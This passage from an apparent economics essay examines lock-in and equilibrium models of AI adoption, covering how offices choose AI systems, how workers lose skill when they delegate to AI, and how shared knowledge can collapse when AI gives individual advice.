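Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, like the number of heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. On average, it takes 3 × 3 = 9 purchases for one system to get three ahead. A quarter of the time, the first three offices all want the same system, so it takes only three.

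| Lead of System A | Chance that A takes over if nobody intervenes | Subsidy on B that wins back offices preferring review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none needed |
| 1 | 67% | none needed |
| 2 | 83% | none needed |
| 3 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 100% | 8 |
| 50 | 100% | 48 |

A regulator who wants some offices to keep reviewing letters therefore has to act early. Once A is 50 ahead, a subsidy of 40 to its rival changes no office's choice, while a subsidy above 52 sways even the offices that prefer speed and drives out A. Arthur warns governments about this problem when they try to keep two such technologies in balance.

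### Why starting conditions don't predict the winner

Someone who knew every payoff in this example, and knew that half the offices preferred each system, could predict that one system would take over but not which one. The winner depends on the order in which the offices' old software fails. The first purchase raises one system's chances from 50% to 67%. Arthur calls such influences "small events" and defines them by what the observer doesn't know. Someone with a complete record of every office's software could have predicted the winner.

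Greater popularity doesn't guarantee success either. If 60% of offices preferred A, B would still take over the market 23% of the time. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that the calculation is the same as for a gambler who plays until he has won or lost a fixed sum.

Not knowing the order matters much less when popularity makes a technology less attractive. Suppose each earlier user lowers a system's value by 1, perhaps because its users share one busy support line. Whenever a system gets three ahead, the next office buys the other one, even if it prefers the leader. The lead never exceeds three, so each system's share approaches half whatever order the offices buy in.

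Lock-in can also mislead people about why an outcome occurred. An inspector who found every new office sending letters unreviewed might conclude that offices didn't care about review, although half of them would have preferred System B if the two systems had been equally widespread. Arthur suggests that historians make this mistake when they explain a technology's success by its superiority. In his account, petrol cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models happened to be better than the steam cars of the day. With the same development, steam cars might have done as well or better.

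### Could somebody have prevented it?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but doubt that markets often get stuck with avoidable mistakes. They distinguish three cases. An early choice may do no harm, for instance because both technologies are equally good. People may regret the choice later, though nobody could have known at the time that the alternative would turn out better. Or people may have known of a better path and been able to take it, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third case against the market, and complain that evidence for the first two is often treated as evidence for the third.

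They give foresight and ownership as two reasons to expect people to avoid bad lock-in. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from one technology and 4 from another. But the second improves faster, and would be better for everyone once more than 30 people used it. If buyers know this and benefit from later users as well as earlier ones, they can all choose the second technology from the start.

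That is an equilibrium, but so is everyone choosing the first technology, since nobody wants to be the only user of the second. Buyers need to expect one another to choose the better one, and its owner can encourage that expectation by paying early users. In the office example, the owner of System B could offer an office that prefers speed slightly more than 2 to buy B, the next such office slightly more than 1, and a third a token amount. A total of just over 3 would secure the whole market. The owner of A could do the same, but Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of the more valuable technology to be able to bid more.

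Their main historical case is the contest between the video recorder formats Betamax and VHS, which others had cited as an example of lock-in to an inferior product. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS, which launched in America in 1977, used a larger cassette that could record for longer. Within months it was outselling Betamax, so an early lead didn't protect Betamax from a product that buyers liked better.

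The economic historian David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replies that path dependence was never a claim that markets fail. He and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean only that a process has entered the basin of a stable equilibrium, which may be better or worse than the others. He also objects to Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, which counts only bad outcomes that everyone would gain from leaving, even after paying all the costs of leaving. He argues that such outcomes are unsurprisingly rare, because people would already have left them, and that the earlier choice may have created the costs of leaving. David adds that people keep patching bad arrangements before they become disastrous, so the damage shows up as years of repair work, which economists may count as productive investment.

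Ownership helps less with the choice between Systems A and B, because the supplier of B can charge for an advantage only if offices value it. Claimants who are wrongly refused benefits don't buy the software, so neither supplier's bid reflects their losses. Systems A and B are also harder to judge than video recorders. Buyers could see how long a tape lasted, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were usually confident about code whose defects they had missed. Competition between owners could therefore make the outcome depend less on luck and still lead to too little review.

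### An economy that keeps reacting to itself

In *Complexity economics*, written thirty years after the adoption paper, Arthur (2013) argued that economists should stop treating equilibrium as the normal case. Equilibrium theory looks for behaviour consistent with the overall pattern that the behaviour produces. Arthur instead asks how people react to the pattern. Their reactions change it, so they have to react again.

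Arthur gives two reasons why this process may never end. First, people often know too little about the future, or about one another's beliefs, for any choice to be clearly the best, so they experiment. Second, each new technology makes others possible and creates a need for still others, as computers created a need for data storage. Such change doesn't need an outside shock, and Arthur calls nonequilibrium the natural state of the economy.

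His main illustration is a simulated stock market from the Santa Fe Institute. The traders are computer programs that generate forecasting rules, keep the ones that work and replace the rest. One rule might predict that a rising price will keep rising. Traders who follow it buy, which pushes the price up and makes the rule look right. Eventually the price gets so high that other rules predict a fall. Traders who follow those rules sell, and the market crashes.

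How often this happens depends on how much the traders experiment. If they rarely try new rules, they end up with identical forecasts that are right on average, as in a standard equilibrium model. With more experimenting, bubbles and crashes appear, and with even more, the market becomes chaotic. So equilibrium is one possible outcome of the simulation. Arthur (2018) recounts in *Kenneth Arrow and nonequilibrium economics* that Arrow, whose work in the 1950s helped make equilibrium the basis of economic theory, oversaw the research programme.

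### When learning doesn't settle down

Review of AI can set off a similar cycle. Suppose an office checks a supplier's letters only when the supplier has been careless, and the supplier is careful only when the office has been checking. If the office stops checking, the supplier becomes careless, so the office starts checking again, the supplier takes more care, and the office stops. The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise, but they will never reach it if each only responds to the other's last move.

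In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017) worked out how often players' best replies form such cycles in two-player games with random payoffs. Cycles become more common as players have more moves and as their interests conflict more. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between their payoffs, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.

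They then simulated six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 moves per player, from 100 starting points each. Some of the simulated players repeated whatever had paid off before, and others tried to outguess their opponents. To predict how often play would fail to settle, Pangallo and colleagues used a simple ratio,

C/(C + n),

where C is the number of moves per player that belong to loops and n is the number of equilibria in which nobody randomises. A game with one two-move loop and one such equilibrium has a ratio of 2/3. Across the games, the ratio was a good guide to how often each of the six rules failed to settle, although some rules did better than it predicted because they could also reach equilibria with randomising.

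The 2.7% is therefore not the share of games in which people would reach equilibrium. A game with a loop may also have an equilibrium that players reach from some starting points. Pangallo and colleagues also acknowledge that real games aren't random. They compare their result with Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so ecologists had to work out how they differ from random ones. Economists who assume equilibrium in complicated, competitive games would have to work out how those games differ from random ones too.

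The simulations that didn't settle were not following equilibrium paths. An equilibrium path can fluctuate too, but people's expectations along it are right on average. In these simulations, players' expectations didn't match the outcomes even statistically.

Milionis and co-authors have also proved that there are games in which no continuous rule for updating strategies leads play to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. The theorem doesn't imply that such failures are common.

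This evidence applies most directly to contests such as the one between the office and its supplier. Loops are less of a threat among the offices choosing between Systems A and B, whose interests are largely shared because each benefits when others buy the same system. The checking conventions among the 20 organisations are also closer to cooperative games than to contests.

### AI systems that react to people and to one another

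In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply ideas like Arthur's to AI, describing AI and the people and organisations that use it as a complex system. Their examples include algorithms that influence the house prices they predict, and AI models that can get worse when developers train them on other models' output. They also expect a small defect in a widely used model to spread to many products built on it. They advise regulators to act early and on a large scale, then keep revising the rules. They do not argue against equilibrium models as such, and a regulator could accept their advice based on the adoption model alone.

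Researchers who study groups of AI agents also worry that agents that learn from one another may go through cycles or sudden shifts, possibly too fast for people to intervene. A search for bad equilibria would miss these changes. In May 2010, for example, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-frequency trading programs probably did not cause the crash, but they made it worse.

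Events like these are too fast to count as institutional drift. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a slower process, extending Arthur's idea of lock-in from products to habits of delegation. It describes five ways of using AI, from working through the reasoning oneself to accepting the output by default. Users move between them depending on how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes.

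A user who mainly wants to get a lot done may start with high trust and check very little. She then notices few errors, so her trust stays high, and she settles into a habit that Hila calls throughput lock-in. Suppose 4% of outputs contain an error and users notice every error in the outputs they check. Someone who checks half the outputs notices one error per 50 outputs, while someone who checks one in twenty notices one per 500. If both judge the system's quality by the errors they notice, the second will think it ten times as reliable.

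Hila models society-wide delegation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by delegating, whatever others do, but when everyone delegates, shared standards of evidence decline and everyone is worse off. Hila proposes that institutions set norms for verification and that users hold one another to higher standards. The argument is based on plausible sketches of how users behave, but Hila doesn't measure how many get stuck in this way.

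The difference between lock-in and a prisoner's dilemma matters for policy. Arthur's market has two possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on early events. A standard one-off prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, which people reach from any starting point. If delegation is a case of lock-in, a temporary push towards verification could be enough. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, people will go back to delegating as soon as the push ends, so the rule has to be permanent. Withdrawing a verification requirement in some workplaces and seeing whether people keep checking would help show which it is.

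### Does any of this show that equilibrium analysis fails?

Arthur's own model suggests that economists can explain lock-in with equilibrium analysis, although his questions and answers in *Complexity Economics* give it as the first example of something they can't. Once A is three ahead, every new office buys A and none could do better by choosing differently. A's market share approaches 100% and stays there, so the process ends at a rest point. David describes locked-in outcomes as Nash equilibria for this reason.

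The period before lock-in fits equilibrium analysis too. Because an office's payoff depends only on earlier purchases, the rule "buy your favourite unless the other system is at least three ahead" is each office's best choice in every situation. The rule is a Markov perfect equilibrium with the lead as its state variable, and the lead's random movements form an equilibrium path. Arthur himself described the choices in the model as neoclassical. An equilibrium model that includes the lead gives the probability of each ending and the time it takes to reach one. Static analysis gives neither, because it only lists the two possible endings.

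Play that never settles is a more serious problem for equilibrium analysis, but it doesn't usually produce drift. In the contest between the office and its supplier, checking falls and then recovers. Chaotic play has no steady direction either. If oversight weakens year after year, something must be keeping it from recovering.

An accumulating stock can do that. Suppose the office goes through a four-year cycle, with two years of checking followed by two years without. Each year without checking costs the staff a tenth of their skill, and each year of checking raises their skill by only 5%. A full cycle then multiplies skill by 1.05² × 0.9² = 0.89, and after six cycles, or 24 years, skill has halved. An observer would see checking come and go while the staff became worse at it. The drift comes from the imbalance between losing and regaining skill, and it would also occur if both sides randomised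 as the equilibrium requires and the office checked about half the time. (People could also fall steadily behind an equilibrium that keeps moving, but that needs a moving target as well as slow learning.)

### What remains of the dispute

Arthur and Sargent disagree partly over what to call an equilibrium. Arthur notes that some economists put bubbles or other disturbances into a random process whose overall statistics stay constant, and then call the whole process an equilibrium. He calls this an equilibrium wrapper and considers the bubbles and disturbances inside it nonequilibrium. Sargent would call many such processes equilibria, even if he and Arthur agreed on every event in the model.

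Pangallo distinguishes equilibrium from nonequilibrium models by whether the modeller solves equations for a variable or computes it directly from other variables. By this definition, Arthur's adoption model is nonequilibrium throughout, even after lock-in, because each office's choice follows directly from its type and the current lead. The two caseworkers who each review five of every eight letters are in equilibrium, because that fraction came from solving for a point at which neither wants to change.

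Choosing between the two kinds of model is then mostly a practical matter. A modeller who solves equations can leave out how people arrive at their choices, so she needs fewer assumptions. Step-by-step models make it easier to include people who differ from one another or who deal only with their neighbours. Pangallo allows that a step-by-step process may reach the same result as solving the equations.

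If offices cared about how many others would buy the same system later, the current lead alone would no longer determine their choices. A modeller could solve for expectations that are correct on average, or assume a rule of thumb, such as that offices always expect the current leader to win. With that rule and strong enough benefits from later users, a lead of one might lock in the market. The two methods can give different answers, and evidence on how offices form expectations would show which is more accurate.

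Pangallo's definition doesn't determine whether people are choosing well. In the adoption model, every office chooses the best system available to it, yet these choices count as nonequilibrium under the definition. To ask whether a caseworker would gain by checking more, we still need the concept of strategic equilibrium. The remaining factual dispute is whether people reach such equilibria, and how long they take compared with the changes around them.

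### Testing a model that can produce almost anything

Supporters of step-by-step models acknowledge that if simulated people needn't choose what is best for them, a modeller can pick behaviour that gives the result she wants. Arthur, one of these supporters, doesn't think this justifies going back to unrealistic assumptions about rationality. He prefers to call simulations controlled experiments, in which the modeller changes one assumption at a time and sees what follows. Such an experiment can show what an assumption implies, but not whether the assumption is true of real people.

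Some supporters make a more modest claim for simulations. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, recommends that AI regulators use them to discover a rule's unintended consequences before introducing it, and values them for this rather than for prediction. A regulator could usefully learn from a simulation that firms might respond to a review requirement by splitting one AI system into several that each fall below the threshold. But she would still need evidence on how many firms would do so before deciding whether the rule was worth having.

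In the simulated stock market, calm and turbulent periods alternate much as they do in real markets. This only weakly supports the model's details, because very different trading rules might produce the same pattern. Equilibrium models are similarly flexible, since the modeller chooses the payoffs and what to include in the state. Either kind of model becomes more convincing when researchers measure its assumptions separately and then use it to predict data they didn't use to build it.

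The adoption model can pass or fail such a test even though nobody can predict the outcome in a single market. Suppose 90 regions choose between Systems A and B independently, and offices benefit only from other users in their own region. The first office's choice should match the eventual winner in about 60 regions, compared with 45 if it had no influence and the regions were otherwise alike. A match in 60 regions could also occur because tastes differ between regions and the first office shares its neighbours' preferences. To rule that out, an agency could assign the first office in each region a system at random. If the model is right, that system should still win in about 60 regions. If the agency instead assigns one randomly chosen system to the first two offices in each region, that system should win in about 75.

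A country's whole system of government exists only once, so researchers have no such sample for it and have to test the parts of the model instead. They could ask offices which system they would buy if one led the other by different amounts, or compare purchases before and after a rival gains users. If offices that value review keep buying System B when A is 20 ahead, the assumed benefit from other users is too large and lock-in is less likely than the model implies.

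## A worker who delegates to AI: skill loss with two possible outcomes

In Arthur's adoption model, each purchase makes an AI system more attractive to later buyers. A single worker's reliance on AI can also reinforce itself. She gets no practice from the tasks she hands over, so her own work compares less well with the AI's, which gives her a reason to hand over more. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) writes this loop as two equations and proves what follows from them.

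### Skill and delegation

A learner faces a steady stream of similar tasks. Her skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance, and the AI has skill a on the same scale. Her delegation level, p, is the share of tasks she gives to the AI. Skill and delegation change together:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − λps],

dp/dt = kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) represents practice. She learns only from the tasks she does herself, and learns faster when she has more left to learn. The term λps represents forgetting, with λ setting its strength. She forgets faster when she delegates a larger share of her tasks and when she has more skill to lose.

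In the second equation, her expected loss on a task is (1 − s)² if she does it and (1 − a)² if the AI does. She delegates more when the AI's expected loss is lower than hers and less when it is higher, and k is how fast she adjusts. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep s and p between 0 and 1 and slow their movement near those limits.

Huang and Vishnoi's default values are a = 0.5, k = 3 and λ = 2. Suppose a learner has a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks. Practice adds 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and forgetting subtracts 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.24, so her skill is rising. But her expected loss is 0.36, higher than the AI's 0.25, so she is also delegating more over time. The outcome depends on whether her skill passes the AI's before she has delegated too much of her practice.

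### One outcome or two

If something holds her delegation level fixed, her skill settles where practice and forgetting balance:

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + λp).

With p fixed at 0.3, skill settles at 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. A beginner's skill rises to this level and an expert's falls to it, so starting skill has no lasting effect.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that when delegation adapts, there are two attractors. In one, the learner has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other she has no skill and delegates everything. Between them is a saddle point, a rest point at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of one third. A learner who starts exactly on the line leading to the saddle moves toward it, but one who starts slightly to either side ends up at the attractor on that side. The line is therefore the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

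The table shows where a learner with an initial skill of 0.4 ends up.

| Starting delegation level | Final skill if delegation stays fixed | Final skill if delegation adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0 |

The learner who starts at 0.3 improves until her skill reaches about 0.43. By then she is delegating about 40% of her tasks, which leaves too little practice for further progress. Because she is still worse than the AI, she keeps delegating more, and her skill falls to zero. The learner who starts at 0.2 overtakes the AI when she is delegating about a quarter of her tasks, and then starts doing more of them herself. Adapting to results therefore causes the first learner to lose her skill but helps the second, whose skill would have stopped at 0.67 if her delegation level had been fixed.

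The boundary slopes upwards, so a less skilled learner can start out delegating less without ending up in the low-skill state. But any learner short of perfect skill will end up there if she starts out delegating enough.

### Good results can hide the loss

Huang and Vishnoi also compare each learner with an identical one who has no AI. If the AI starts out better than the learner, using it can improve her results at first, but they prove that after some point she always does worse than she would have without it.

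The learner who loses all her skill would have trouble noticing it. Her average loss, counting the AI's share of the work, starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.25, and never climbs back to 0.33. An employer who looked only at finished work would see an improvement. The damage is visible only when she is compared with the unaided learner, whose loss falls towards zero.

A better AI can hide the loss of skill for longer, because the AI may keep its advantage until the learner would have caught up with it unaided. From a skill of 0.4, catching up takes 0.74 arbitrary units of time if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 10.9 units if it is 0.9. A better AI also enlarges the low-skill basin. If the AI's skill is 0.7 instead of 0.5, even the learner who starts by delegating 20% of her tasks loses all her skill. For any starting point, there is an AI good enough to lead the learner to the low-skill state.

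The theorem about long-run losses depends on the strong assumption that practice eventually takes everyone to perfect performance, and therefore past any AI. This is plausible for a student learning algebra, but much less so for tasks that AI already does better than any human expert. On those tasks, a learner who delegates everything may always produce better work than one who practises. The reason to keep her skilled would then have to be something these equations leave out, such as her ability to catch the AI's errors or take over when it fails.

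### Moving the boundary

Because the starting point matters, a small early change can have a large effect. If the learner with a skill of 0.4 practises alone until she reaches 0.5, she can then delegate 30% of her tasks and still end up with full skill.

Huang and Vishnoi also study three changes to how learners adjust their reliance. One is to make delegation less appealing, for instance by adding friction. An extra perceived loss of 0.11 per delegated task makes an AI with a skill of 0.5 look like one with a skill of 0.4. That is enough to keep the learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and a delegation level of 0.3 out of the low-skill outcome. Another is to penalise AI-written work when a teacher detects it. With the penalty they use, a 44% chance of detection would have the same effect. Such a penalty suits a classroom better than a workplace that pays for the AI and wants its staff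 to use it.

The paper's remaining proposal is for learners to reduce delegation faster when the AI does worse than they do. This enlarges the high-skill basin, but only for people who start out better than the AI. The learner at 0.4 does worse than the AI from the beginning, so the rule never applies to her while she could still reach either outcome.

Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a guide to possible patterns and have not fitted it to data. They tried several variations, mostly in simulations, and the two outcomes persisted. For example, if learners pick up something from reading the AI's work, they keep some skill even in the low-skill state. Their skill level there is about 0.17, instead of zero, when this learning is half as strong as forgetting. Huang and Vishnoi also found that overestimating the AI shifts the boundary in the same way as a real improvement in the AI.

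A more serious limitation for this subject is that, in the model, either the learner or the AI does each task. The caseworker who checks an AI draft falls in between, since careful checking may maintain some of her skills and let others fade. Huang and Vishnoi leave the separate effects of writing, reviewing and repairing to future work.

### Do people lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.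 The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the study and found no other direct evidence of this kind of skill loss.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

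| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, though not against a smaller one. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and some of the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did very few examinations in the last phase.

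Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. So skill might fall during use and recover afterwards. This would fit Huang and Vishnoi's equations, in which a learner who loses access to AI recovers from any skill above zero. Neither study tests the claim of two outcomes, because the doctors didn't gradually choose how much to delegate. They also carried out every examination themselves, with the AI only pointing things out.

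Other colonoscopy studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and co-authors in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. Doctors with high detection rates improved faster, and those with low rates stayed about the same. A process with two outcomes could produce such a split, but so could ordinary differences in how quickly people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, although the study included only six doctors.

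The evidence for harm is stronger when people are still learning and the AI does the task for them. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises two such studies. Bastani and co-authors gave high school students an AI tutor without safeguards. The students solved more problems while they had it, but after the researchers took it away, they did worse than classmates who had never used it. Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Those who relied on AI gained little speed on average, and afterwards they were worse at reading and debugging code by themselves.

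Whether people lose skills seems to depend on how they use the AI. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies in which programmers and students who delegated whole tasks lost understanding, while some other ways of working with AI preserved learning. The evidence on calculators is another reason to be cautious about predicting decline. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that using calculators improved students' skills.

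Most of this research covers hours, weeks or months, and a low score just after people lose access to an AI doesn't prove lasting harm. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, make this point about experiments in mathematics and reading. They also cite estimates that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in weeks to months. If those estimates apply to checking letters, skill could decline far faster than in the benefits office example, where it falls by a tenth a year and takes about six and a half years to halve.

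Researchers have mostly tested half of the loop, from using AI to losing skill. To test the whole loop, they could take people with equal skill, have half start by delegating 20% of their tasks and the other half 30%, and then let everyone choose how much to delegate. Huang and Vishnoi's equations imply that the groups should move apart if the boundary lies between the two starting levels, and converge if both levels lie on the same side of it. The researchers would need to give everyone occasional random tasks without AI, because people who choose which tasks to keep will probably keep the ones they are good at.

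### Is this an equilibrium explanation?

Huang and Vishnoi use "equilibrium" throughout to mean a rest point, not the outcome of a game. The learner in their model has no rivals to anticipate, and she responds to recent results without working out where they lead. The drift is her movement towards one of two rest points, and her starting position determines which.

Even a complete list of the rest points wouldn't show which one a learner reaches. If the learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and a delegation level of 0.2 adjusts faster, with k = 10 instead of 3, all the rest points, including the saddle, stay in place. But she now increases her delegation too quickly to overtake the AI, and she loses all her skill. This supports the critics' complaint that an analyst who studies only the end states can miss what determines the outcome.

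The model is weaker evidence against strategic equilibrium, because it contains no strategic interaction and its learner doesn't look ahead. If she did, she would probably practise unless she were very impatient. For the first 0.74 units of time, working alone from a skill of 0.4 would give her worse results than full delegation, with a total loss of less than 0.08. After that she would do better, and her advantage would grow towards 0.25 per unit of time.

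Under other assumptions, even a learner who looks ahead may let her skill decline. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Caosun and Aral in which a decision-maker foresees the long-run loss and still finds it rational to use AI heavily enough to cause it. We therefore can't tell from skill loss alone whether people foresaw it. Singh and colleagues also mention a study by Poulidis and co-authors in which learners asked for too much help even when they understood the long-term harm, so a warning about skill loss might not be enough to prevent overuse.

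### From one learner to an institution

In an institution made up of many such learners, averages can hide important differences between them. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, simulates workers who copy colleagues with better results. Those who work unaided gain skill, and those who use AI lose it. Among simulations that start with 70% of workers using AI and an average skill of 0.6, some end with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it, depending on who has the skill. Skill among unaided workers affects the outcome about three times as much as skill among AI users, because colleagues can see the unaided workers' results and copy them. An office that measured only average skill and overall AI use could therefore misjudge where it was heading.

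Lambiotte also separates forgetting from relearning. Whether a population that relies on AI can return to unaided work depends on how fast people relearn. A worker who stops using AI does poorly at first, and colleagues will copy her only if she improves before she goes back to it. How fast people forget affects how easily the population comes to depend on AI. In one simulation, Lambiotte doubles the benefit of AI for a limited time, as a period of low prices might. When the boost lasts 15 units of time, the population always returns to mostly unaided work, but when it lasts 17, heavy use of AI always persists. If workers reconsider their habits once a week, 17 units is about four months. Lambiotte hasn't fitted the model to real workplaces, and its workers don't look ahead either.

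Competition can remove the two outcomes. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people produce it, because it all looks alike. If this effect is stronger than the effect of skill loss, the population settles at a mix of people who work with AI and people who work without it. The effect of similarity probably matters more for novelists than for caseworkers, whose letters don't have to be original.

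An institution can also take the choice of how much to delegate away from Huang and Vishnoi's learner, which she can't do herself. A rule that everyone must do 70% of their tasks unaided fixes the delegation level at 0.3, so skill settles at 0.54 wherever it started. The rule protects people who would have lost all their skill, but it also holds back those who would have stopped delegating and reached full skill.

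Hiring changes the result too. Suppose the benefits office replaces a fifth of its staff each year with newcomers whose skill is 0.8, while everyone else's skill still falls by a tenth a year. Average skill then settles at about 0.57 instead of falling towards zero, and stays above 0.4, the level at which reviewing is worthwhile. But this depends on someone training the newcomers. If every office relies on AI and leaves training to others, the supply of skilled applicants will run out, much as a society can use up its shared knowledge.

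Singh and colleagues analyse this problem with rival employers, which brings back strategic equilibrium and produces effects that a model of one learner can't show. In their model, a firm can keep workers involved in tasks that the AI does better. This lowers output today but maintains skills the firm may need when the AI fails. A firm whose workers can't leave gives the least skilled workers the most practice, because they have the most to learn. When workers can move and firms can't compete on pay, firms may instead give the most practice to their more skilled workers, who care most about building skills that other employers value. If workers respond only weakly to such opportunities, firms invest less in skill than they would if nobody could leave. Two identical firms may end up in different roles, with one training workers and the other drawing on the shared pool of labour.

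Finally, skill in an institution may be harder to rebuild than one person's skill, because people learn from one another. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, assumes that practice builds less capability when mentors and established routines have disappeared. With AI use held fixed, this produces two stable outcomes, whereas Huang and Vishnoi's model has only one. Comparing two offices with the same limit on AI use, one that starts with experienced staff and one that starts without, could help tell the models apart. Huang and Vishnoi's equations imply that the offices' skills will converge. If Battu is right, the second office may never catch up under the limit alone, and would first need to bring in enough experienced people to teach the rest.

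## A society's stock of knowledge: optimal choices that erode a common resource

A whole society can't replace lost expertise by hiring from elsewhere, as an office can. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to the knowledge everyone draws on when AI gives each person good advice about their own case. Their model is the strongest recent attempt to explain AI-driven erosion within equilibrium economics. Everyone in it correctly chooses what is best for them, yet shared knowledge can shrink until it is useless.

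### Learning that helps other people

To decide a claim, a caseworker needs general knowledge of how the benefit rules work, including the latest court rulings, and context-specific knowledge of the claimant's circumstances. The two are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. Acemoglu and colleagues take an extreme case, in which knowing everything about the claimant is worth nothing to a caseworker who misunderstands the rules.

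When a caseworker works through a difficult file, she learns about both the claimant and the rules. Her knowledge of the claimant helps her decide the claim, while what she learns about the rules also spreads to other caseworkers through conversations, notes and online forums. She gains almost nothing from this spread, because one person's contribution to the common stock of knowledge is tiny. Economists call such a side effect on other people an externality.

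AI advice about the individual claim replaces the part of her effort that benefits her, so she puts in less effort and contributes less to the shared understanding of the rules. In the basic version of the model, AI itself adds nothing to general knowledge.

### The law of motion

Let X be the precision of general knowledge, defined as one divided by the variance of people's errors about it. From one period to the next it changes according to

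1/(next X) = 1/(X + C) + Σ²,

where C is the combined contribution of everyone's effort and Σ² measures how much the world changes between periods, for instance through new rules or new diseases. If Σ² is 0.25 and nobody contributes, a stock of 2 falls to 1.33 in one period. Keeping it at 2 takes a contribution of 2. However hard people work, X can't exceed 1/Σ², which is 4 here.

Each person lives for one period and weighs the private benefit of effort against its cost. If her effort makes only a small difference to her overall precision about the claimant, her best choice is approximately

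effort = (R × G(X))^ε.

G(X) is the chance that general knowledge is accurate enough for the decision, which in the model means an error smaller than 1. R is the rest of the private return to effort, and it falls as AI advice improves. The exponent ε is the elasticity of effort, or how strongly effort responds to the private return.

The caseworkers' choices form a strategic equilibrium in every period, but no caseworker has to guess what her contemporaries will do, because her payoff depends on the stock of knowledge she inherits and not on their choices. The stock is the state variable, and its movement from one generation to the next is an equilibrium path.

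### Why collapse needs elastic effort

A small stock recovers if people supply more effort than is needed to maintain it. Halving a small stock cuts the effort needed to keep it steady to about a quarter. It also cuts G(X), and with it the return to effort, by about 30%. If the elasticity ε is 2, people then supply half as much effort as before, which is more than enough, and the stock grows back. If ε is 6, they supply an eighth as much, and the stock keeps shrinking. The dividing line is an ε of 4, at which the effort people supply also falls to a quarter.

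When the elasticity is above 4, zero knowledge is an attractor. As long as AI advice isn't too accurate, there is also a high-knowledge attractor, with a tipping point between them. More accurate advice lowers the high-knowledge attractor and raises the tipping point until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, knowledge collapses to zero whatever the starting stock.

An example with invented numbers shows the sequence. Let ε = 6 and Σ² = 0.25, and let AI advice of accuracy τ raise a caseworker's precision about the claimant from 1 to 1 + τ. Suppose the combined contribution is

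C = 100 × G(X)⁶ × exp(−3τ)/(1 + τ)³,

where everything after G(X)⁶ is the reduction in effort due to AI. A decision is good if the caseworker is accurate enough about both the rules and the claimant.

| Accuracy of AI advice (τ) | Tipping point | Stock in the high outcome | Long-run chance of a good decision from a high start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 3.8 | 65% |
| 0.35 | 0.075 | 3.0 | 69% |
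| 0.5 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 62% |
| 0.7 | none | none | 0% |

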